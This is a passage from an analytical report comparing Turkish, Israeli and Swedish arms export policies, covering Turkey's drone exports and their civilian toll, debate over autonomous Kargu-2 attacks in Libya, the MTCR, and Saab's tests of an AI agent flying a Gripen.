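| December 2020 | The United States sanctions the Turkish state's arms procurement agency and bars export licences to it | No direct substitute, but the sanctions did not name Baykar, a private company |

Only the refusal to sell Turkey Predators and Reapers came early enough to explain why the TB2 exists. The other refusals came after the TB2 had entered service and mostly affected the components used in it and its successors.

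Turkey's TB2 drone depended on a camera turret made in Ontario by L3Harris Wescam, which lets the operator find a target and mark it with a laser for the bomb to follow. Canada suspended arms permits in October 2019 after Turkish troops entered north-eastern Syria. It made an exception for the turrets in 2020, but suspended their permits again that October, when TB2s appeared in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. In April 2021 it cancelled 29 permits, having concluded that Turkey had broken its assurances about how it would use the equipment. But Aselsan had already tested its own turret on a TB2 in November 2020. Designing such a device takes longer than the few weeks since the second suspension, so the embargo must have hurried a replacement that was already well advanced. Canada reopened licensing in January 2024, after Turkey approved Sweden's entry into NATO.

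Engines have been harder to replace. Baykar's larger drone, the Akıncı, first flew on Ukrainian turboprops, and the Kaan prototypes use American jet engines. ProPublica examined photographs and videos of TB2s to find out how Western technology had got into them, and Senator Robert Menendez pressed for an investigation into whether American exports had helped. So for years Turkey controlled its finished "national" drone and who could buy it, but had much less control over the supply of parts.

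A military threat explains the start of the programme better than industrial competition does. Turkey was fighting an insurgency and first tried to buy a foreign system, but the American refusal meant it had to build its own. The Turkish army received the TB2 two years before Qatar ordered it. Commercial motives explain much more of the programme's later development.

### Baykar's dependence on foreign buyers

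Turkish defence and aerospace exports rose from $2.28 billion in 2020 to $10.02 billion in 2025, and their share of all Turkish exports rose from 1.5 to 4.2 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish defense and aerospace exports maintain uninterrupted growth* (2026). Haluk Görgün, who heads the state procurement agency, put exports for January to November 2026 at $9.3 billion, 25 percent more than in the same months of 2025, and exports for the latest twelve months at $11.85 billion (Anadolu Ajansı's *Savunma ve havacılık ihracatı 11 ayda 9,3 milyar dolara ulaştı*). The twelve-month total looks high partly because more than a fifth of it comes from December 2025, the best month on record. Even so, exports of about $0.7 billion in December 2026 would be enough to make the year a record.

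Those totals also include warships, armoured vehicles and missiles. Baykar's exports alone came to $2.2 billion in 2025, and the company told Anadolu Ajansı (*Baykar*) that exports brought in more than 90 percent of its revenue. The hypothetical aircraft maker in the previous section needed to make 63 percent of its sales abroad before its design could compete with an import. Baykar could perhaps survive on Turkish orders, but only as a far smaller company. The rest of the industry depends less on exports. Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s arms revenues hit record $14.5B as growth tops Israel, UAE* (2026) puts the combined 2025 arms revenue of five Turkish firms at $14.5 billion. Even if those five had made all of Turkey's defence exports that year, exports would be only about 70 percent of their arms revenue.

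Baykar's owners also have family ties to the government that approves its exports. Its chairman, Selçuk Bayraktar, is President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's son-in-law, so refusing the company an export licence would cost the president's relatives money, on top of any cost to the defence budget.

The TB2's commercial success seems to have changed the government's aims. Crisis Group (2024), which researches armed conflicts, says officials in Ankara are surprised and proud that the drone did so well, and increasingly see drone sales as important for the growth of the arms industry and perhaps for Turkish influence abroad. Much of the TB2's appeal is its price. Crisis Group estimates that a TB2 costs around $5 million and an American Reaper around $20 million, so buyers can better afford to risk losing a TB2.

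### Buyers and their wars

According to Drone Wars, 24 countries have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021, and another eight that already had armed drones have also bought Turkish ones. The count covers only large reusable drones.

Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and used them that autumn to retake much of the territory it had lost to Armenian forces in the 1990s. The drones arrived so quickly that Turkish contractors may have flown them. Ukraine used TB2s against advancing Russian columns in early 2022, but at least eight crashed or were shot down, and they have rarely been seen since that August. In Libya, Haftar's air defences easily destroyed TB2s until Turkey brought in frigates, missiles and jammers to protect them. On its own, the TB2 is most useful against an enemy that cannot shoot down aircraft, so governments fighting insurgents are its natural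 customers.

Several of those governments have killed many civilians. Burkina Faso received five TB2s in the spring of 2022. That August its army admitted that air strikes had killed up to 37 civilians, and victims' families told Reuters that drones had carried out the strikes. Human Rights Watch documented further civilian deaths from Bayraktar strikes in January 2024. By April 2024 Burkina Faso also had at least two of the larger Akıncıs. In Mali, drone strikes around Kidal killed at least 12 civilians in November 2023. More TB2s were reported there in January 2024, and Akıncıs by that November. Turkish officials may have considered the reports of civilian deaths, but they evidently still approved the later sales.

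Turkey does not always stick to one side, either. In 2020 its drones helped drive the forces of the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar away from Tripoli. In April 2026 Reuters reported Turkish and Chinese drones at an airbase that Haftar's army controls, and satellite images from August showed two Akıncıs in eastern Libya. Contractors probably operate the drones, so this may be a foreign deployment rather than a sale. At least one sale lost Turkey another customer. Serbia angrily cancelled a planned TB2 purchase after Turkey supplied Kosovo.

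Turkey now also offers its customers the kind of industrial deals that small producers usually demand from larger ones. Saudi Arabia will co-produce the Akıncı, Kazakhstan has a contract for a factory to build Turkish Anka drones, and Baykar announced a maintenance centre in Morocco. Each agreement makes it slightly easier for the partner country to become an exporter itself.

As early as 2022, the former Turkish diplomat Alper Coşkun urged Ankara, in *Strengthening Turkish Policy on Drone Exports*, to match its new position in the market with careful adherence to the norms on arms sales. Failing to do so may have consequences beyond individual strikes. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025), in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, argue that the spread of drones has made civil wars easier to start, longer, deadlier and harder to end.

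### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A human operator decides when a TB2 fires. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a four-rotor loitering munition that one soldier can carry. It explodes when it dives onto its target, and it has image-recognition software for finding vehicles and people.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo on the country, published a 548-page report in March 2021. In two sentences on the fighting around Tripoli in 2020, the Panel wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without a data link to the operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Nearly three months later, news outlets began asking whether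 a robot had killed someone on its own for the first time.

The Panel did not establish that an autonomous attack took place. Its use of "or" leaves open which weapon carried out any given attack. Even if a munition is programmed to work without a data link, its operator may or may not use that ability. The Panel also named no date, place or victim of an autonomous attack in this passage.

Some of the coverage also misread the Panel's phrase "significant casualties", which refers to losses of equipment, namely Pantsir air defence systems that the UAE had delivered. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for the Red Cross, reprints an otherwise careful article from The Verge that makes several of the points above but says Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" from these weapons.

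Experts quoted in the article disagreed about how much to infer. Zachary Kallenborn thought the Panel "heavily implies" that the Kargu-2 used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that it could be used that way but saw no proof that it had been, and noted that artillery was firing in the same battle. Turkish officials denied the story. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told reporters that the weapon needs an operator to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. İsmail Demir, then head of the procurement agency, said that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order (TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*). Both men had an interest in denying the story, but the disputed passage does not prove them wrong.

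Eyewitnesses could not have determined whether a Kargu-2 was attacking autonomously because, as Kallenborn noted, it would look exactly the same under manual control. Only the munition's own records or a candid operator could show which mode was in use. This is an example from a real war of the verification problem behind the security dilemma described earlier.

Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor, considers the search for the first victim misguided. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Nasu writes that the Kargu-2, unlike the TB2 or the Israeli Harpy, is designed to attack people. The important legal issue is whether its software can recognise soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and retreating troops are especially likely to include both. Nasu thinks that a commander could still use such a weapon lawfully in an area without civilians, and that a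 treaty banning such weapons would fail. But restricting the weapon to areas without civilians would not protect wounded soldiers, so it addresses only part of Nasu's concern.

The Panel's evidence on the embargo was much stronger. It held Turkey responsible for transferring Kargu-2s to the Tripoli government, as well as frigates, air defence missiles and Anka drones. When European warships tried to inspect a freighter on its way to Misrata in June 2020, three Turkish frigates blocked them. Turkey said the ship was carrying medical supplies, an explanation the Panel called "totally unconvincing". The UAE, Russia and Jordan were meanwhile breaking the same embargo on Haftar's side. Turkey therefore had a military reason to supply a government under attack from well-armed opponents, but that didn't make the deliveries legal.

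### Autonomous swarms in 2025 and 2026

Güleryüz no longer plays down what the Kargu can do by itself. In July 2025 STM released a video of six Kargus flying in formation towards a mock vehicle and mock soldiers (STM, 2025). The swarm divided itself up, and the three drones with anti-personnel warheads dived at the soldiers while the three with armour-piercing warheads dived at the vehicle.

On 20 May 2026 the company repeated the demonstration with live warheads and 20 drones, during a Turkish military exercise that drew personnel from 50 countries. According to STM (2026), one operator controlled the launch, and the drones then flew to the area, detected and classified targets, divided the targets among themselves over a radio network and attacked together. Güleryüz called the result "the fully autonomous destruction of targets". No central computer directs the swarm, so it can continue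 after losing some drones.

That description fits the definition of an autonomous weapon much better than anything the Panel wrote about Libya, but it comes from STM, which has a product to sell. STM wrote that the targets were "designated", so someone may have approved them or marked out the area beforehand. One person could hardly have judged 20 nearly simultaneous attacks individually. The test also shows little about safety. A drone that can tell a dummy vehicle from a group of dummy soldiers may still fail to tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, which is the case that worries Nasu.

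STM says it has exported the Kargu to 15 countries on four continents. It does not say which of them have the swarm software, and some may not. A customer that already owns the drones may need little more than new software to add swarming. Baykar is entering the same market, and in May 2026 it showed its K2 attack drone and two smaller loitering munitions, the Mızrak and Sivrisinek, for the first time (Gazete Vatan's *Baykar SAHA EXPO 2026’da geleceğin teknolojilerini sergileyecek* (2026)). Turkey has shown little interest in new international limits on such weapons and abstained on a UN resolution about them in 2023.

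### Which states acquire armed drones

Molly Campbell compiled the CNAS dataset from public information about transfers of military drones of every size between 1995 and September 2023. It includes sales, leases, gifts and resales. She found 633 transfers, about 40 percent of them to Europe. Africa received 33 in the 25 years to 2019 and 51 in the next four years or less.

Armed drones are a small part of this total, but Turkey dominates their sale. Since 2018 China, Turkey and the United States have made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries, of which Turkey made 65 percent, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent. Using the same data, JNS counts 47 armed-drone transfers by Turkey since 1995, 34 by China, 12 by the United States and 8 by Iran. Nearly all of Turkey's transfers have therefore taken place since 2018. These are counts of deals, so a gift of two drones counts the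 same as Poland's purchase of 24, and secret transfers are presumably missing.

*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) tests which characteristics made countries more likely to pursue armed drones or to obtain them, using data from 1994 to 2019 on when each country took either step. Security threats such as terrorism did not fully explain the pattern. States seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones, which fits Drone Wars' suspicion that Turkmenistan and Kyrgyzstan may have bought theirs for prestige.

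Their most useful result is that non-democracies were significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones from 2011 to 2019, whereas being a democracy had made no significant difference from 1994 to 2010. They attribute the change to China's entry into the export market. China was willing to sell to governments that had few other suppliers. The data end before most of Turkey's exports, and the change could have other causes, including the spread of insurgencies after 2011. But the explanation is plausible, and it matters a great deal for judging whether refusing to sell achieves anything.

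### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The main international limit on drone exports is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which seven Western governments set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members, including Turkey but not China. Members agree on common guidelines and apply them through their own laws. The regime is not a treaty, and members face no penalty for breaking the guidelines.

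The guidelines divide missiles and drones into two categories by range and payload. Category I covers systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members should approve their export only rarely, under a "strong presumption" of denial. Category II covers less capable systems, which members judge case by case. The Reaper falls in Category I, but the TB2 does not because it carries only about 150 kilograms. The Kargu, with a range of 10 kilometres, is too small for either category. No rule in the regime depends on whether a weapon chooses its own targets.

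Washington applied the presumption strictly to its own drones, and CNAS blames this "self-imposed adherence" for the rise of Chinese and Turkish competitors. CNAS (2017) advised the first Trump administration to treat drones more like ordinary aircraft and to adapt its interpretation of the regime. In July 2020 the administration announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour, including the Reaper, as Category II. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review large drones as it reviews crewed aircraft. The guidelines did not change, but the United States, which had applied them most strictly, chose to interpret them more loosely so that its own companies could compete.

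The first loosening made little difference. CNAS itself reports that the United States rarely exported armed drones even after July 2020. Price is one likely reason. Croatia is paying around $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, training and maintenance, or about $16 million per aircraft, while Canada's contract for 11 American drones and their equipment comes to more than $160 million per aircraft. Most of the recent American customers on Drone Wars' list are rich allies such as Germany, Belgium and Denmark. Burkina Faso would not have joined them, however the United States interpreted the MTCR. American restraint probably helped China win customers in the Middle East, but it explains much less of Turkey's success in Africa.

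Turkey's own drone sales are a harder problem for the regime. Baykar advertises a payload of about 1,500 kilograms for the Akıncı, three times the Category I limit, and the drone's range is far above 300 kilometres. On a plain reading of the rules, Turkey regularly exports drones that it and other members have promised to export only rarely. The United States was in a weak position to object after July 2020.

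### Would buyers have found another seller?

Exporters often defend a sale by saying that a refusal would only send the buyer elsewhere. Turkey and the UAE are both examples. Turkey responded to an American refusal by building its own drone. The United States approved a sale of Reapers to the UAE in 2020 but paused it the next year, and by September 2022 Turkey had delivered 20 TB2s to the UAE. Ethiopia reportedly used Chinese, Turkish and Iranian drones in a single war, so a refusal by any one supplier might have changed little. Nigeria was flying Chinese armed drones years before it bought Turkish ones.

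New sellers seem to supply some countries that would otherwise have gone without armed drones, rather than merely taking business from other sellers. Horowitz and colleagues found that more non-democracies obtained armed drones once China began to export them. Similarly, three-quarters of the countries that have bought Turkey's armed drones since 2021 had none before, although China had been exporting them for years. Some, such as Kosovo and the NATO members, would have been unlikely to buy from China. The wars of 2020 also increased demand for drones, but it is hard to believe that all 24 countries would have acquired them as soon without Turkey.

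The alternatives are also sometimes worse. Jordan was so unhappy with its Chinese drones that it put them up for sale, and by 2019 only one of Iraq's was reportedly still operational. Refusing to sell weapons to a government can still save lives if it ends up with worse ones or fewer of them.

The argument is weaker still for autonomous weapons, at least for now. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, calls their spread inevitable, but it distinguishes crude weapons that an armed group could build from commercial parts, finished military products, and systems that only the richest states can afford. Export rules will not stop armed groups from building the crude weapons. According to the paper, progress on finished products depends more on "will and ethics" than on technical obstacles, so the decisions of companies like STM,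 and of the governments that license them, still matter.

The argument's main flaw is that it leaves out delivery time. CNAS credits Turkey's success partly to fast delivery, and a supplier that delivers quickly is hard to replace in a war. Azerbaijan ordered its TB2s in June 2020 and went to war that September. Another seller might well have agreed to supply drones, but if it had needed a year to deliver them, they would have arrived too late.

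## Israel and Sweden: two export-dependent arms industries

Turkey's drone sales grew out of an insurgency, an American refusal to sell it armed drones, and a company with family ties to the president, so it is hard to isolate the effect of needing foreign buyers. That effect is easier to study by comparing Israel and Sweden, which each have about ten million people and an arms industry with far more capacity than their own forces can use. If export dependence alone weakened restraint, one would expect the two governments to write similar export rules and approve similar sales.

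### Competition in Israel, coordination in Sweden

The political scientist Marc DeVore compared how the Israeli and Swedish arms industries adapted to a global arms market after the Cold War. Both faced far larger rivals. Each of the world's ten largest arms companies sold over $11 billion of weapons a year, and only five states had procurement budgets bigger than that. Most analysts expected this pressure to push every state towards the same open-market policies, which would leave small states at a disadvantage.

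DeVore found that the two states instead adapted in ways that suited their existing economic institutions. Israel made its companies compete for contracts and liberalised its import and export policies. Sweden's government worked with business groups to open selected companies to foreign capital and prepare them to sell abroad. For example, Britain's BAE Systems bought a large stake in the aircraft maker Saab in 1998 and helped market its Gripen fighter. Both approaches preserved a substantial arms industry. Israel's largest arms company ranked 39th in the world in 1991 and 34th in 2012, while Sweden's rose from 41st to 32nd.

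Israel and Sweden ended up exporting different kinds of arms. Aircraft made up 43.5 percent of Swedish arms exports between 2003 and 2012, followed by armoured vehicles and radars. Missiles were Israel's largest reported category, at about a quarter of exports, and drones were growing fastest. A seller keeps less control over loitering munitions than over fighters, because the munitions need far less support after delivery.

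Israel was never a fully free market in arms, because the state owns two of its three largest arms companies. It is less of one now, since deals between governments made up more than half of its 2025 export contracts by value. Globes' *Israel's defense exports hit new record* links the growth of such deals to buyers' demands for know-how and production lines, which can account for about 30 percent of a contract. Israel's defence ministry therefore coordinates sales too.

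### From the Lavi to drones

Israel started making its own fighters after France, which had sold it most of its combat aircraft, stopped supplying them in 1967. Israel Aircraft Industries (IAI) began building versions of the French Mirage. Lifshitz (2020), a defence economist and former head of Israel's finance ministry, describes this as the standard pattern, in which states first invest in arms industries for strategic and political reasons.

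IAI's most ambitious project was the Lavi, a fighter of its own design that first flew on 31 December 1986. American aid paid for much of the development, and the engine was American. Eight months later the cabinet cancelled it by 12 votes to 11. The finance ministry and much of the military command feared that it would crowd out other weapons, and the United States wanted Israel to buy F-16s instead, which it did. The decision suggests that military need narrowly outweighed the interests of the aircraft industry.

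Israeli forces were already flying domestically made reconnaissance drones over Lebanon in 1982, before the Lavi fighter was cancelled, so the cancellation did not create Israel's drone industry, although people sometimes claim it did. But IAI laid off thousands of workers, and after the Lavi Israel's arms industry concentrated on drones, missiles and electronics, which cost less to develop than a fighter.

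The alliance with Washington also made these companies more dependent on foreign buyers. Evron (2013) explains in *Between Beijing and Washington* that the aid agreements obliged Israel to spend much of its procurement budget in the United States, so Israeli companies lost orders at home and had to export more. Exports came to provide over 70 percent of the industry's income.

### The Harpy and the dispute over China

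One of the new products was the Harpy, a loitering munition that IAI designed to destroy air defence radars. According to FlightGlobal, it patrols an assigned area under autonomous control and attacks any hostile radar that is switched on nearby. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon because no operator approves the attack, but it needed no modern AI because it homes in on radio signals.

Israel sold Harpys to China in the 1990s, but its arms sales to China began much earlier, for commercial reasons. Iran had been a major customer until the Shah fell. As that market collapsed, Israel's prime minister and two senior colleagues took China off their list of forbidden buyers, partly out of concern for the arms industry. They also judged that Washington would not object. Evron counts more than 60 deals with China by 2000, worth between $1 billion and $2 billion. An Israeli businessman arranged them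 in secret for a commission of over 15 percent.

Washington's tolerance ended with the Phalcon, an Israeli airborne radar system that China had ordered in 1996. American officials argued that it would help China in a war over Taiwan and might lead to American deaths. The system contained no protected American technology, so they had no legal veto, but they hinted at cuts in military aid. Israel cancelled the sale in July 2000.

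The Harpy dispute was more serious. China had as many as 100 Harpys, according to the Arms Control Association, and by 2004 some needed work. Israel said it was supplying spare parts, while American officials suspected an upgrade with new sensors. According to an Israeli newspaper account carried by DefenceTalk, American sensitivities led Amos Yaron, who ran the defence ministry, to hold back seven kits that China requested in 2004. If that is right, Israel had already begun to restrain itself, though too late to satisfy Washington. The United States suspended joint projects, including work on the future F-35 fighter. In May 2005 Israel agreed not to upgrade the Harpys, according to Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* (2005).

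The two governments signed a classified memorandum that August, and accounts of it conflict. Evron, drawing on Israeli press reports, writes that it required American approval for military and dual-use exports to China. A Pentagon spokesman quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal* said it created no veto. Both accounts may be accurate in a sense, because Washington restored cooperation only gradually, as Israel carried out its promises, and so had little need for a formal veto. Evron also reports that American reviews of certain sales to China took so long that some deals fell through.

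The dispute concerned Taiwan and American technology. Neither government seems to have objected to the sale because the weapon chose its own targets.

### The 2007 export law

Until 2006, the same defence ministry unit promoted and licensed Israeli arms exports. The foreign ministry had little say, and the main reason to refuse a sale was the risk that sensitive technology would reach an enemy. American officials blamed this arrangement for both crises and insisted that Israel change it.

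Israel's defense ministry moved licensing to a separate agency in 2006, and parliament passed the *Defense Export Control Law, 5766-2007* the next year (Israel Ministry of Defense, 2007). The law requires one licence to market a weapon and another to export it. Two foreign ministry officials sit on each advisory committee, and ministers settle disputes that the two ministries cannot. The law also adopts the control lists of the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar voluntary group for conventional arms, although Israel belongs to neither.

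This did tighten Israel's export controls, and those on China went further than Washington's own. According to Evron, the defence ministry barred Israeli companies from selling security equipment for the 2008 Beijing Olympics while other Western companies did good business there.

The law protected civilians in a customer's country much less. Its listed grounds for refusing a licence include the exporter's record, the type of equipment, the user and the intended use, but not human rights. The Israel Ministry of Defense mentions "human rights aspects" at the end of its separate licensing guidelines. Officials may give that factor weight, but the law's list does not require them to.

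Azerbaijan, for example, bought Israeli loitering munitions and used them against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020. Evron cites reports that Israel hoped in return to operate against Iran from Azerbaijani territory, so the sales had a military purpose as well as a commercial one. Israel did enforce a limit in 2017, when it suspended a company's licence to sell Azerbaijan one type of loitering munition. The company's staff had allegedly used one against an Armenian position during a demonstration, which the company denied.

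### Record sales and fewer licences

Israel's arms exports have since grown, with contracts signed in 2025 worth $19.2 billion, nearly 30 percent more than the year before, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026). That is about 3.3 times the $5.8 billion the ministry reports for 2015, although it describes the increase as a quadrupling in a decade (Israel Ministry of Defense, *Israel MOD Defense Exports Update 2025*, 2026).

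| Region | Share of 2024 contracts | Share of 2025 contracts | Value in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | 54% | 36% | $6.9 billion |
| Asia and the Pacific | 23% | 32% | $6.2 billion |
| Middle East and North Africa | 12% | 15% | $2.9 billion |
| North America | 9% | 13% | $2.5 billion |
| Latin America and Africa | 2% | 4% | $0.8 billion |

The 2024 shares come from the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports*, where the Middle Eastern row covers only the Arab states that joined the Abraham Accords. Fabian (2026), in *Israeli arms sales break record for 5th year in row*, reports that the ministry believes European demand remains high despite sanctions over the war in Gaza. Yet the shares imply that European contracts fell by about $1.1 billion, even with Germany's expanded purchase of Arrow 3 interceptors, and that growth in sales to Asia more than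 offset the decline.

Missiles, rockets and air defence made up 29 percent of the 2025 total, and drones only 4 percent. Much of the boom therefore consists of missile defence systems, which raise fewer humanitarian worries than armed drones.

Israel's Ministry of Defense is open about needing the money from exports. Its director general, Amir Baram, said that the budget for building up the armed forces "relies heavily on these partnerships", and the ministry has made sales easier to approve. Its *Israel MOD Advances Major Reform to Boost Defense Exports* (2025) describes a plan to move most unclassified products to single-stage licensing and to exempt marketing to many more countries. Draft regulations from July 2026 would extend the exemption to some classified products, according to Herzog's *Client Update* (2026). CTech's *Israel moves to accelerate defense exports as global arms competition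 intensifies* reports that a parliamentary committee approved the first stage of the reform that August.

Officials promise stronger enforcement in return, but Ynet reports that the new oversight is mainly meant to protect sensitive information. Supervision was already weak in places. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Aspects of the Ministry of Defense's Supervision and Control* (2025) found that the ministry did not monitor who acted as paid go-betweens in export deals, although companies had promised them hundreds of millions of dollars between 2022 and 2024. Officials learned of one unusually high fee by chance. The agency also has a large workload. It handled about 5,900 applications for new export licences and 16,000 for marketing licences in the first eleven months of 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel targets $20 billion in defense exports by next year*.

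War explains part of this. Israel has been fighting since October 2023, and the ministry told companies to put domestic needs ahead of foreign orders (Greenberg, 2025, *Israel announces defense export record*). One would expect that of a government arming against a threat. But war does not by itself require easier licensing. The ministry's reasons for easing it were revenue, foreign policy and a stronger industry.

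### Why Sweden kept building fighters

Sweden also learned to distrust foreign suppliers. In 1940 the United States stopped delivery of fighters that Sweden had ordered, and Swedish engineers hurriedly designed one of their own from steel and plywood. Sweden stayed outside military alliances for the rest of the century. With the Soviet Union nearby, it wanted an air force that no foreign government could ground, and Saab built four generations of jet fighters to equip that force.

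The Swedish parliament approved the country's latest fighter, the Gripen, in 1982. Military threat explains that decision well, but it doesn't explain as well why Sweden kept the programme. The Soviet Union collapsed before the Gripen entered service, and Sweden later cut its air force to about 100 fighters, half the number it had ordered. Sweden still kept spending on the programme and sought customers abroad, leasing surplus aircraft to the Czech Republic and Hungary, which suggests industrial motives.

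The next version, the Gripen E, depended on exports from the start. Parliament agreed to it in 2012 on condition that another country also bought at least 20. Switzerland planned to buy 22, but its voters rejected the purchase in May 2014. Brazil, however, had chosen the Gripen five months earlier. Sweden ordered 60 and Brazil 36, so one foreign customer accounted for more than a third of the production run.

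Russia's invasions of Ukraine have since restored the military case for a national fighter. But Sweden joined NATO in 2024, which weakens one of the original arguments for building one, because Sweden could now buy the F-35 as its neighbours have done. The government has postponed the choice and is paying for studies. Development of technology and demonstrators will run to 2030, according to Janes, and Saab intends to fly uncrewed aircraft "with fighter-like characteristics" by then.

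### Gripens for South Africa and Brazil

South Africa was the Gripen's first export customer. In 1999 it ordered 28, later reduced to 26, as part of a larger arms package that included British Hawk trainers. The government told voters that offsets from the whole package would create about 65,000 jobs. Critics doubted that the country needed the fighters and that the jobs would materialize. By 2013 the air force had put 12 of the 26 into storage because it could not afford to fly them all.

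The sale also led to long-running corruption allegations. In 2011 Saab said that BAE had used their joint South African company to pay a consultant about 24 million rand without Saab's knowledge. A South African commission of inquiry found no evidence of corruption in the arms package, but a court set aside its findings in 2019 because the commission had not investigated properly. This doesn't prove that bribes won the Gripen contract, but it does show that the usual safeguards achieved little in a sale between two democracies.

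Brazil asked for technology rather than unrelated investment. Its contract, signed in October 2014, was worth about 39 billion Swedish kronor. Saab agreed to train more than 350 Brazilian engineers and technicians in Sweden, set up a design centre in the state of São Paulo and have 15 of the 36 aircraft assembled in Brazil. Brazilian engineers also helped develop the two-seat version. Brazil already had a capable aircraft maker, Embraer, that could use the experience.

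Brazil had no hostile neighbour to justify buying the Gripen E, so technology and status are more likely motives. It also rejected the American F/A-18 after the revelation that US intelligence had spied on President Dilma Rousseff. But the Gripen E has an American engine, and Washington must approve the engine's re-export. Brazil has therefore gained design skills, but the aircraft is still subject to American control.

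### An AI agent flies a Gripen

On 28 May 2025 an AI agent called Centaur took control of a Gripen E in flight. Centaur is made by the German company Helsing, in which Saab owns a small stake. The flight was the first of three that Saab (2025) announced the following month. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated combat beyond visual range, where pilots rely on radar and long-range missiles, and signalled to the pilot when to fire.

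On the third flight, on 3 June, the agent flew against a real Gripen D, though Saab did not say who won. The testers varied the starting distance and speeds, and at times cut off data from the command system to see whether the agent could manage without it. The weapons were simulated, according to The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. A safety pilot was ready to take over throughout, according to Airframer's *Centaur AI guides Gripen E through autonomous Baltic combat* (2025).

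Centaur as tested was not an autonomous weapon, because the pilot still decided whether to fire. The older and much simpler Harpy attacks without anyone making that decision. Making the Gripen do the same would take little extra engineering, though. If software can choose when to fire and alert the pilot, connecting it to the trigger mostly requires permission and safety testing.

The flights fit DeVore's account of Swedish coordination very closely. The state procurement agency paid for the whole project as part of its studies for a future fighter, and Saab brought in a foreign partner to supply the skill it lacked. Saab said the aim was to counter future threats, but its head of advanced programmes, Peter Nilsson, also presented the flights as proof of how quickly the company can offer customers new capabilities.

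Saab stressed that the agent ran on a standard Gripen E, which Brazil also flies, rather than an experimental aircraft. A future customer might therefore receive an AI pilot as a software update long after Sweden had approved the sale of the aircraft. The update would need its own licence, but refusing one to an established customer is harder than refusing a first sale.

### Swedish licences for undemocratic buyers

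Swedish law bans the export of military equipment without a licence, and the authorities should grant one only if the sale serves Swedish defence or security and does not conflict with foreign policy.

| | Israel | Sweden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who issues licences | An agency inside the defence ministry | A separate agency, the Inspectorate of Strategic Products |
| Who else takes part | Foreign ministry officials, and ministers in a dispute | An advisory council of politicians from the parties in parliament |
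| Undemocratic buyers | Not among the law's listed grounds for refusal | Since 2018, grave democratic failings are an obstacle to a licence |

Sweden's rule on democracy came out of a scandal. In 2012 Swedish Radio revealed that a state research agency had secretly helped Saudi Arabia plan a missile factory. The defence minister, Sten Tolgfors, resigned. Sweden let its military cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia lapse in 2015, and in 2018 parliament tightened the licensing guidelines so that the inspectorate has less room to approve a sale the worse the buyer's democratic record is.

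Sweden can still approve arms sales to autocracies. The inspectorate weighs the obstacle against Sweden's own defence interests, and the guidelines are more lenient about follow-on deliveries to existing customers. The United Arab Emirates had bought Saab's GlobalEye surveillance aircraft before the change and ordered two more afterwards.

Thailand is another difficult case. A government installed by the army after a coup chose the Gripen in 2007. Matthews and Maharani cited the plan as an example of Thai purchases that had little to do with any military threat. In July 2025, however, Thailand used its Gripens to bomb Cambodian positions during a border conflict, the aircraft's first known use in combat. Saab announced a contract for four more the next month, after a ceasefire, so Swedish restraint evidently did not rule out further sales to a customer of 17 years.

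### How far export dependence explains the two records

Both states depend on arms exports enough to face the pressure. In recent years Saab has made more than half of its sales outside Sweden, somewhat less than the 70 percent that Evron gives for Israel's industry. Both countries have also sold arms to governments with poor democratic records and helped customers build their own weapons. In these respects they behave alike, as the export-dependence argument predicts.

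Both countries also gave way when Washington objected to a sale. In 1977 the United States blocked Israel from selling Kfir fighters to Ecuador, and in 1978 it stopped Sweden from selling the Viggen, the Gripen's predecessor, to India. Both countries had a strong commercial need for the sales, but the aircraft used engines of American design, so the United States could veto their export.

Alliances can also weaken restraint on arms exports. Although American pressure made Israel much stricter towards China, Sweden relaxed its policy on Turkey in order to join NATO. It had stopped approving arms exports there after Turkey's 2019 offensive in Syria, but resumed approvals in September 2022, when it needed Turkey's consent to join the alliance. The inspectorate said that Sweden's application had strengthened the security case for exports to NATO members.

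Military threats have loosened the rules in both countries. Sweden had long avoided sending weapons to countries at war, but days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 it sent Ukraine 5,000 anti-tank weapons. Many people would call that a good decision, but it shows that fear can override a licensing norm without pressure from industry.

Israel and Sweden differ most clearly in how they treat isolated governments. Sweden counts a buyer's bad record against a sale, though this does not always stop the sale. For Israel, such a buyer can be more attractive. Evron points out that Israel gains more influence over a regime with few other suppliers, and that arms sales have helped Israel break out of its own diplomatic isolation. Israel reportedly supplied arms to apartheid South Africa, while Sweden supported the anti-apartheid movement. Export dependence cannot explain this difference,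 because both industries needed foreign customers.

Domestic law explains some of the difference, but law is partly a result of politics. Swedish voters and parties cared so much about the Saudi affair that a minister lost his job, and they then wrote that concern into the guidelines. Israel changed its law to repair an alliance, so its controls are strictest on what concerned its ally. The products also matter. Few poor or isolated governments can afford a fighter jet, so Sweden probably faces fewer tempting offers than a country that sells small drones and missiles. Two cases are too few to show precisely how much each factor contributed.

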